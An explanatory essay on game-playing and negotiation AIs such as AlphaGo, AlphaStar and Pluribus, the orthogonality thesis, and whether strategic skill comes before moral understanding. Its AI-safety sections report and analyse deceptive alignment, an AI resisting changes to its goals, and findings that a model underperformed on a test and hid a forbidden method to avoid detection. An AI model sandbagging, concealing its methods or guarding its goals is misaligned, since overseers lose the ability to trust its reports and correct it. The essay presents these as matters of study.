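# Game-playing and negotiation AIs that are good at strategy but have no moral concepts

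## Two expectations: strategy first or morality first

Game-playing AI systems choose moves in games such as chess, Go, poker or the board game Diplomacy, where the result also depends on what the other players do. Researchers have long used games to measure progress in artificial intelligence because games have fixed rules and clear results. Over the past decade, several of these systems, including AlphaGo and the strongest poker programs, have overtaken the best human players. Their developers trained them to raise a score through extensive practice and taught them nothing about right and wrong.

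Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gained their abilities differently, by learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing. By 2023 they could discuss a broken promise or an unfair division of money quite sensibly, but they were still poor at carrying a plan through a long task.

These histories bear on an old question in AI safety, whether machines will become good at strategy before or after they grasp human values. Much of the early writing pictured a strategy-first order, in which a machine became a capable strategist before it grasped what people care about. Since 2023, a number of writers have claimed that language models followed a morality-first order, becoming competent with moral concepts before they could act strategically.

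### How machines learn to play and to talk

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that the actions that led to higher reward become more likely. It learns to increase the total reward over time, which textbooks write as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a board game, the designers can simply give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every move before the end.

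A program that learns this way needs an opponent, so in self-play it plays copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, and it can play millions of games without any human taking part.

Language models begin with pretraining. The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, next token, which may be only a piece of a word) in a passage that a person wrote. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that really came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce this penalty across a large share of the text on the internet. Developers then fine-tune the model in a shorter round of training, often by reinforcement learning with rewards based on human judgements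 of its answers. A modern language model is therefore a product of both prediction and reinforcement learning, but unlike a Go program that learned through self-play, it learned from human writing first.

Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* argues that a system that learns purely from reward has only the "values" its designers put into the reward signal. A language model also learns from how people praise, accuse, excuse and promise in the text it is trained on. To predict the next word of an argument about whether somebody behaved badly, it has to represent something about how such arguments go. The model thereby acquires what the essay calls a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what they count as reasonable or harmful.

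### Zero-sum and mixed-motive games

Games also differ in how far the players' interests clash. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs u₁ and u₂ add up to 0 for every outcome, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Go is zero-sum, and so is two-player poker if the house takes no cut. In such a game, no outcome is better for both players than another, so they have nothing to bargain over.

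In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Much of ordinary life, including trade and friendship, involves a similar mix of shared and conflicting interests.

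The number of players matters too. With three or more, two of them can gain together at the expense of a third, even when the total prize is fixed. This makes it useful to form alliances and to have a reputation for keeping them. Players therefore have far more opportunity to make and break promises in a game like Diplomacy, where seven players negotiate, than in two-player Go.

### The orthogonality thesis

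Most of the debate about machines and values starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) treats intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible agents can vary almost independently, so "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with" almost any final goal. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept the thesis in nearly the same words.

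Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A final goal is whatever an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples are deliberately silly: counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi for ever, or maximising the number of paperclips in the future. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) observes that people struggle to accept that an intelligent agent could have such goals, because they expect wisdom and benevolence to accompany intelligence, as they suppose happens in clever humans.

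Bostrom allowed for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long. He also answered the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover moral truths, and that perhaps nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it. The objection fails if the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was right that belief alone never moves anyone to act. Bostrom argued that even if Hume was wrong, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override the moral belief, or might be superb at planning but lack some further faculty that a full grasp of morality requires.

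The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice, whether that goal is arbitrary or respects human beings. Nor does it imply anything about how often training will produce a given combination of intelligence and goals. It is consistent with a world in which every AI ever built turned out kind, and with a world of paperclip maximisers. The Cosmos Institute essay overlooks this when it suggests that, if the thesis applied strongly to language models, the world should by now have seen clearer cases of catastrophe. The lack of such cases would count against a forecast of how AIs will turn out, but not against a claim about which agents are possible.

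### Where the strategy-first order comes from

Moving from possibility to a forecast requires a view about what builders will find easy and in what order a machine will learn things. Bostrom gave part of that view in the same paper, where he remarked that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. The rest comes from what he named the value-loading problem.

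Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopted Bostrom's term in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He called the problem of how to build a superintelligent system that wants outcomes that are good for intelligent life over the long run the most important issue about superintelligence. He had explained why he thought this was hard in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), where he imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be further from its centre. Throwing her out of the building would satisfy the request. Adding a button for the user to press if they regret the outcome does not help, because an outcome in which a falling beam kills the user before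 they can press it also scores very well. Yudkowsky's point was that a wish leaves out nearly everything the wisher cares about, and that the full list, though finite, is long.

A long list is hard to write down, and timing makes it dangerous. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading guide to the chapter on value loading in Bostrom's 2014 book, explains that designers could wait until the machine has the concepts it needs to represent human values, but by then it may be superintelligent and able to resist any change to its motives. Leaving the machine switched off until it is clever enough to understand would not work, according to the guide, because it would have to gain those concepts by interacting with the world for a time, and it would already be running on some other set of goals while it learned.

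Bostrom's 2012 paper also explains why the machine is expected to resist changes to its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing them, whatever they are. In the strategy-first order, the machine starts with a crude goal, becomes good at pursuing it, and understands what people wanted only when they can no longer use that understanding to change its goal.

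Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4, the language models OpenAI released in 2020 and 2023, before it could match humans in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to the remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, no machine could have talked about honesty until it was almost too powerful to control.

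This outlook also includes the image of the machine as a player in a game. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in a 2019 interview that giving a more intelligent machine the wrong objective would amount to setting up a chess match between it and humanity, which humanity would lose.

### The morality-first claim

Those quotations from Bensinger and Yudkowsky come from the post that did most to spread the opposite view, Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett thought people at MIRI should see alignment (making an AI pursue what its makers intend) as easier than they once had, now that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. His argument was about what MIRI had called value identification, the problem of specifying a function that can distinguish valuable outcomes from worthless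 ones about as well as people do. He argued that GPT-4 was on its way to being such a function, because anyone could describe an outcome to it in words and ask whether the outcome was good.

Barnett argued that GPT-4 gives its judgements openly, in a form that people can inspect and perhaps build on. This is a stronger claim than that the model understands human values, since a machine could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or keep silent. He set the bar at the judgement of an ordinary person because, he said, Yudkowsky's parable required only the judgements its reader would make. According to one commenter on the post, people in Yudkowsky's circle believed in 2007 that only a superintelligence could extract approximate human values, and that it would kill everyone first. The commenter noted that by 2023 a language model had extracted them and people were still alive.

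The machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope hold a view similar to Barnett's. They argue that the old worry about specifying values correctly is now much weaker, because modern systems learn values from human-made data along with everything else. Bostrom's book does discuss machines that learn values, so the criticism applies more to the book's emphasis than to its actual claims.

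The version that depends most directly on the order of learning concerns deception. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also posted under the name DavidW, David Wheaton (2023) discussed the fear that an AI might learn some goal of its own, notice that it was in training, and behave well until nobody could correct it. He argued that this could happen only if the model pursued goals, those goals extended beyond the current training episode, and the model understood both what its trainers wanted and that it was in training. The outcome depends on which of these the model develops first.

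Wheaton considered trainers who want a model that follows instructions within ethical limits. If the model already has a roughly correct concept of this when it begins to acquire goals, he argued, training can attach the goal to the concept. Any flaw in the concept will then worsen performance, and training will correct it, because the model has no separate aim to protect. But if the model had first come to want paperclips, then once it understood its trainers and its own situation, it could fake good behaviour and so shield the paperclip goal from correction. He thought pretraining makes it likely that the concept will come before the goals, because it teaches a great deal about instructions and ethics and gives a model little reason to acquire long-term aims. The training penalty applies to one word at a time, so the model gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy now for accuracy later.

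Wheaton's estimate of less than 1% rests on this reasoning about how training works, not on an experiment. He also limited it to areas with plenty of pretraining data and named robotics as a possible exception. Later evidence complicates the view that models understand ethics but know little about their own situation. The Cosmos Institute essay, which defends a morality-first view, describes findings that Anthropic published in April 2026 about its model Mythos. The model appeared to underperform on a test to look less suspicious. In rare cases it reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay compares this to people cutting corners under pressure and does not attribute it to an alien goal. That may be right, and the findings do not establish the hidden long-term aim that Wheaton's estimate is about. But they show that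 a model familiar with human norms can still behave in ways that look much like concealment.

### Knowing and caring

The usual reply to the morality-first claim is that it addresses the wrong problem. As Barnett summarises the position of Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares, the difficulty was always getting an AI to care about human values, not to understand them. An AI might know exactly what its makers meant and still do something else. MIRI's 2017 research agenda gives an example from biology. Natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and people can understand this without coming to abhor contraception.

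Barnett accepted the distinction and said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, but he disputed what MIRI had expected. In a 2017 talk, Soares had described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which fills a cauldron and keeps pouring until the room floods, and had called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. The broom faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected two difficulties, writing the goal down and making a machine pursue it, and that language models had eased the first.

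Both sides accept that moral understanding does not guarantee good conduct, but they disagree about how much early understanding helps. Wheaton thinks it helps enormously, because training can build on a concept the model already has. But a model with a rich picture of the world has many other concepts that training could build on instead, including "whatever the person marking this answer will like". On most training examples, that goal and real honesty lead to the same behaviour. An early concept of honesty makes honesty available as a goal, but something else has to make training select it.

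A related objection to the Cosmos Institute essay is that a model can represent a norm without being bound by it, just as an actor can play a saint without being one. The essay responds that later training has something to work with only because the model has learned the whole range of characters, from saint to villain. This is a fair description of why fine-tuning needs so little training, but it does not show that the fine-tuned model is bound by the norms it has learned.

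These arguments can easily confuse strategic skill, having a moral concept, and acting on one. Strategic skill is the ability to choose actions that reach a goal when others, whether opponents or partners, are also choosing. A moral concept is an internal representation of something like honesty, harm or fairness that a system can apply to new cases. A system acts on a moral concept when the concept guides what it does. A swindler has strategic skill and an excellent concept of honesty, which he needs to predict what his victims will believe, but he does not act on it. A chess program never lies to its opponent, but this is not evidence of honesty, because it cannot tell the opponent anything.

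### Why the game-players are a test case

Game-playing systems are the closest thing to the machine that the older writers imagined. Designers gave each one a goal that could be stated in a line, such as winning the match or ending up with the most chips, and it developed much of its skill through practice. A program that learned only from its own games could have developed moral concepts only through play, since nobody supplied them and it had no human writing to learn them from. Such programs therefore offer a way to see whether strategic skill leads to moral understanding or can exist without it.

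Game-playing AIs could also provide evidence against the morality-first claim. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, it would count against the essay's view if an agent that had learned without human language, demonstrations or feedback proved as easy to align as a language model. A program that learned a game purely by self-play is very nearly such an agent.

These programs are narrow, so they cannot settle what a machine with general ability would be like. Playing Go doesn't involve deceiving people or treating them unfairly, so it would be unsurprising if a Go program had no concept of honesty, whichever generally develops first, strategy or morality. Diplomacy is a harder test because its players win by talking to one another. Cicero, which Meta built to play the game, had to send messages to people who would act on them.

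## How systems for Go, StarCraft and poker learned to win

Two groups built the best-known game-playing programs of the late 2010s. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind made AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, and Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University made the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus. Each program receives a description of the game as one player sees it and outputs a move, or a probability for each possible move. The DeepMind programs learned mainly from whether they won or lost, and the poker programs from how many chips they won or lost. The programs differ in how they practised and in whether they started from human games.

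### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. According to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, against about 35 and 80 for chess. No computer can examine every way such a game might continue, so a program has to consider only plausible moves and judge positions without playing them out to the end. AlphaGo had a neural network for each task.

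The policy network takes the board position, laid out like a small image, and outputs a probability for every legal move. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. At each position, training raised the probability the network gave to the move the human player had made. Language models learn from text in much the same way, by predicting the next word. On positions outside its training set, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other research group.

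A network that predicts human moves also predicts human mistakes, so DeepMind continued training with self-play. A copy of the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made the moves it played in won games more likely and those it played in lost games less likely. This penalises good moves in lost games, but such errors average out over very many games. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations for every move.

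The second network learned a value function, which estimates a player's final result from a given position as one number from −1 to +1. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, the network memorised the results. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network could recognise the game instead of judging the position. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million new positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

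During a match, AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulated many continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it took the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q was the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u was proportional to P/(1 + N), where P was the policy network's probability for the move and N was the number of times the search had tried it. Leaving out the scaling constant, a move with P = 0.4 had a bonus of 0.4 before its first visit and 0.1 after three visits. The search therefore began with moves that a strong human would consider, and relied more on its own results as the bonuses shrank. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. After all the simulations, it played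 the move it had visited most often.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate people than with the stronger one trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine. It also beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a human professional on the full-sized board. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, according to course notes from the University of Alberta.

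### AlphaZero

DeepMind then trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go through self-play alone, without human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero began by moving at random, with no knowledge of how to play each game beyond its rules.

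It has a single network with two outputs: a set of move probabilities, p, and a value, v. In self-play, tree search picks the moves for both sides. The share of visits that the search gives to each move forms a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because the search has looked ahead. The game ends with a result z of +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

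l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was far off. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large, which discourages memorising. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from.

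AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. DeepMind set the terms, including one minute per move and 1 gigabyte of memory for Stockfish's table of positions, so the margins may partly reflect those settings. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000, so AlphaZero's search, guided by its network, was far more selective.

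AlphaZero also arrived at the common human chess openings without having seen them. A program can find the same moves as people without imitating them, since a move that works well for people can also work well for a program. The learning method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

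### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a real-time war video game in which much of what the opponent is doing is hidden, unlike in Go and chess, where both players can see the whole board. Each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and commands an army, and loses if all their buildings are destroyed. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar plays the game. The program takes in an overview map and a list of the units it can see, with their properties. At each step it chooses a type of action, the units to carry it out, the target, and when to look at the game again, from about 10²⁶ possible combinations. To keep the contest fair, DeepMind made AlphaStar view the game through a camera window like a human player's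 and limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people by predicting human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings. This alone made it better than 84% of human players. It then learned by reinforcement, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and no discount for later rewards (γ = 1). During this stage it also received smaller rewards for following a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) taken from a human game, and a penalty for straying from what the network trained by imitation would have done.

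The human games mattered because random exploration almost never discovers a complicated plan. An agent that fights well with ground troops does worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. It would have to find a long and exact series of steps by chance before aircraft became useful. In a simplified test, agents with no human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent. Agents that used the human data in every way DeepMind had devised reached 1,540.

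Self-play had a further problem in StarCraft, where strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. A program that trains only against its latest self can cycle through such strategies indefinitely, forgetting how to beat opponents it once defeated. DeepMind measured this forgetting by recording each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. That rate was 46% for plain self-play and 71% for a mixture of self-play and games against past versions.

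DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents. The main agents played against themselves and against frozen copies of past players, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. "Main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses, while "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the whole league. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players.

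DeepMind tested the final agents on the game's official online matching service, using anonymous accounts. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), calls it the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without any restrictions on the game. Vinyals and colleagues caution that opponents who did not know they were facing AlphaStar could not practise against it, so the test did not directly measure whether people could learn to exploit it.

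### What it means to be unbeatable

Some months before the final AlphaStar results, Brown and Sandholm noted in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that AIs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 had beaten top humans, but that people had then learned to beat the AIs as they gained experience. They suggested this might be because the training methods did not guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

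A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's equilibrium strategy is to pick each of the three with probability 1/3. No opponent can beat this strategy on average.

In any two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the favoured seat. The strategy is "unbeatable" only in this sense, and it may not win as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, it only ties on average against someone who always plays Rock, while always playing Paper would win every time. But a player who switched to Paper could be beaten by an opponent who switched to Scissors. In a complicated game, ordinary opponents make mistakes, and the equilibrium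 player gains from them without needing to know anything about the opponents.

Some forms of self-play provably approach such a strategy. The poker programs are based on one of these, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007).

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a player has to act in the same way in all the situations that look the same from their seat. CFR treats such a group of situations as a single decision point. A decision point might be "I hold two kings, and my opponent has just raised". The program stores one running total for each action available there. It then repeats the following steps, here in the version that Libratus used:

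1. The program plays a hand of poker against a copy of itself. At first every total is zero, so both sides choose at random.
2. For one of the two players, it works out what each available action would have earned at every decision point, including the actions that player did not take. It can do this because it has both strategies in memory.
3. It calculates the average of those earnings, weighted by how probable each action was under the current strategy.
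4. For each action, it subtracts this average from what the action would have earned, and adds the difference to the action's running total. The total is the action's regret.
5. It chooses new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. An action with a negative total gets probability 0, and if no total is positive, the choice is random again.
6. The two players swap roles, and the program plays the next hand.

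The word "counterfactual" refers to step 2, where the program works out what would have happened. In the original algorithm, the program also multiplies each difference by the probability that the cards and the other player's choices would lead to that decision point. The sampling version gets the same effect by reaching more probable decision points more often.

Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors picks its first move at random and the opponent plays Rock. Rock would have earned 0, Paper +1 and Scissors −1. Subtracting the average of 0 gives regrets of 0, +1 and −1. Only Paper has a positive total, so the program plays Paper next. This time the opponent plays Scissors. Rock would have earned +1, Paper −1 and Scissors 0, and since the program was certain to play Paper, its average is −1. The new regrets are +2, 0 and +1, so the totals are now 2 for Rock, 1 for Paper and 0 for Scissors.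 The program will next play Rock two-thirds of the time and Paper one-third.

"Regret" here is a difference in chips that the program stores and uses to set probabilities. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, say that it represents "how much the AI regrets having not chosen that action". This wording helps readers remember the definition but describes the program poorly, because the quantity is not a feeling. People can also regret a wrong they did to somebody else. Counterfactual regret measures only what a player could have won for itself, so it has no term for such wrongs.

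CFR's guarantee applies to the average of all the strategies the program has played, which may be much better than the latest one. Suppose players A and B have practised for a long time, A has won u chips per hand on average, and each player's average regret is below a small number ε. The game is zero-sum, so B has averaged −u. Since B's regret is below ε, no fixed strategy could have earned B more than −u + ε against the way A played. A's average strategy therefore earns at least u − ε against any opponent. By the same reasoning, nobody can earn more than u + ε against B's average strategy, so each player is within 2ε of the best possible result. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that ε shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds halves the bound.

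The proof depends on replacing B's winnings with −u, which is possible only in a two-player zero-sum game.

### Why one bet in three should be a bluff

A single poker decision can illustrate an equilibrium strategy. The pot contains 1 chip and the last card is on the table. The bettor is equally likely to hold the best possible hand or a worthless one. The opponent's middling hand beats only the worthless one, and the opponent doesn't know which the bettor has. The bettor can bet 1 chip or check (decline to bet). If the bettor bets, the opponent can call by matching the chip or fold and give up the pot.

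The opponent's choice depends on how often the bettor is bluffing. Let x be the share of bets that the bettor makes with nothing. A call wins 2 chips against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 1 chip against the best hand, so on average it earns

2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1.

Folding earns 0. The opponent should always fold if x is below 1/3 and always call if x is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, calling also earns 0.

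The bettor's choice with nothing depends in turn on how often the opponent calls. Let c be that probability. A bluff wins the 1-chip pot when the opponent folds and loses 1 chip when the opponent calls, so on average it earns

(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c.

Checking with a worthless hand earns 0. The bettor should always bluff if c is below 1/2 and never bluff if it is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, both choices earn 0.

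The two strategies are stable together only where neither side can profit by changing, which is where one bet in three is a bluff and the opponent calls half the time. The bettor always bets with the best hand, because that earns 1.5 chips on average against 1 for checking. To make bluffs a third of all bets, the bettor should then bluff with half of the worthless hands. This table gives the bettor's average winnings if the opponent learns the bettor's habits and replies as well as possible:

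| Bettor's habit with nothing | Share of bets that are bluffs | Opponent's best reply | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 0 | Always fold | 0.50 |
| Bet half the time | 1/3 | Calling and folding do equally well | 0.75 |
| Always bet | 1/2 | Always call | 0.50 |

A bettor who never bluffs wins a quarter of a chip less per hand than one who bluffs at the right rate, because the opponent can safely fold to every bet. With a pot of P and a bet of B, bluffs should make up B/(P + 2B) of bets, and the opponent should call with probability P/(P + B). If the bet is twice the pot, two bets in five should be bluffs.

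CFR finds these proportions without any instruction to bluff. At the start both players choose at random, so half the bets are bluffs and calling earns an average of half a chip. The regret for calling rises, and the opponent calls more. Once the opponent calls more than half the time, bluffs lose money and the bettor makes fewer of them. When bluffs fall below a third of all bets, calling loses money too. The strategies swing back and forth, and their averages settle at 1/3 and 1/2. The program never needs to represent what the opponent believes or the idea of misleading somebody, though this doesn't settle whether its bluffs count as deception.

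### Libratus and Pluribus

Real poker has the same logic on a much larger scale. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and players bet in four rounds. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on a poker-playing language model, reports that a program called Cepheus computed a near-perfect equilibrium in 2015 for the two-player version with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹³ decision points. The no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶¹.

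Libratus takes in its own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far, and outputs a probability for each action, including several sizes of bet. It optimizes for chips won. The first of its three parts shrinks the game by grouping similar hands and similar bets, so that the 55 million possible hands in the third round go into 2.5 million groups. It then runs CFR on the smaller game to produce what Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint strategy. In the later rounds, the second part works out a more detailed strategy for the situation on the table, with constraints that stop the new strategy from creating a weakness elsewhere in the game. The third part computes responses to bets that opponents have made and that the blueprint lacks.

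In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top specialists in two-player poker. Carnegie Mellon University reported that Libratus beat each of them and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, or about $14.70 at the stakes they played for. According to Brown and Sandholm, its methods use neither human data nor expert knowledge of poker.

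Pluribus followed in 2019 and plays six-player poker. Its inputs, outputs and goal are much the same, and it too began by playing at random and practised against copies of itself. Computing its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimated would cost about $144 to rent. After the first betting round, and sometimes during it, Pluribus searches for a better strategy than the blueprint. In this search, it assumes that each player still in the hand may switch to any of four strategies for the rest of the hand, including one that folds more often and one that raises more often.

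Before acting, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then looks up the action for the hand it has. This keeps its bets from revealing its cards. If a player bet only with the best possible hand, the others would learn to fold. Carnegie Mellon University published a video of Pluribus winning a hand against professionals with a very large bluff.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Over 10,000 hands with five professionals and one copy of the program, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another 10,000 hands, in which one professional at a time faced five copies, it won an average of 32, with a standard error of 15. Both results are statistically significant by the test they used (p = 0.028 and p = 0.014), after a statistical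 technique removed much of the luck of the cards. They are good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than these players as a group, but much weaker evidence about any one opponent, because the technique could not reduce luck in the humans' individual scores.

Pluribus won at six-player poker without the guarantee that protects an equilibrium player in a two-player zero-sum game. That guarantee depends on one player's gain being the other's loss, which no longer holds with six players. Players who each choose an equilibrium strategy independently may also fail to reach an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each work out a different one and take their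 place in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. This problem doesn't arise in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what can happen in self-play when both players could gain. CFR starts by playing at random in this game too. Against a random opponent, cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3, so random play averages 2.25. The regret for cooperating is therefore −0.75 after one round, and from the second round on, the program always defects. Both copies then collect 1 point a round when they could have had 3, so a guarantee of not losing is of little use here. This is not an error in the algorithm. Brown and Sandholm note that in every finite game CFR provably eliminates actions that, like cooperating here, always earn a player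 less than some alternative.

### What the human games contained

AlphaZero, Libratus and Pluribus learned their strategies without human games, although Libratus used its opponents' bets during the match to decide which gaps in its strategy to fill. AlphaGo and AlphaStar began by learning from human play, but not from anything people had written or said. Each of AlphaGo's training examples paired an arrangement of stones with the place where a person put the next one, and each of AlphaStar's paired what a player could observe in the game with the command the player gave.

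A system trained on records of human games can pick up human habits. AlphaStar used human build orders, and Vinyals and colleagues think its human starting point explains why it did not seem to exploit certain advantages that its controls gave it over people. Such a system does not pick up the reasons behind a habit in the same way. Two StarCraft players who made the same moves, one from good sportsmanship and the other from fear of a penalty, would leave identical replays. If a strong player let a beginner win out of kindness, the record would show a loss. DeepMind used only winning games in AlphaStar's final round of imitation training, which would have left out the kind player's moves.

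## Whether such systems have any moral concepts

Even if a program cannot pick up moral concepts from records of human games, it might develop them through practice. AlphaZero developed several concepts that nobody had given it, such as king safety, and researchers found them by examining its network's activity. The same methods could in principle reveal a moral concept if a game-playing network had one.

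### What would show that a network has a concept

A neural network processes a position in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a concept in these numbers by training a probe, a small program that predicts the concept from the activations alone. The concept might be whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, which researchers can check on any board. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If it is accurate on positions it did not see in training, researchers can decode the concept from the network.

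A probe may succeed because it is powerful enough to work out the answer by itself, so researchers compare its results with those of the same probe trained on the raw board or on a copy of the network with random settings. Even if the probe does much better on the trained network, the network might not use the information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes information, meaning activity that correlates with something in the world, from use, meaning activity that affects what the system does next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a climate model. Somebody could work out where the jet streams are from the model's numbers, but nobody would want to say that the model understands jet streams.

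To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. In a well-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then used probes to work out which squares held black or white pieces. Linear probes made many errors while more complicated ones did well, which left room for the sceptical view that the network had no real representation of the board. Later work showed that a linear probe succeeds if it is trained to detect whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that if researchers alter only the activations that represent part of the board, and the network then predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board,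 they have strong evidence that it uses those activations to keep track of the game.

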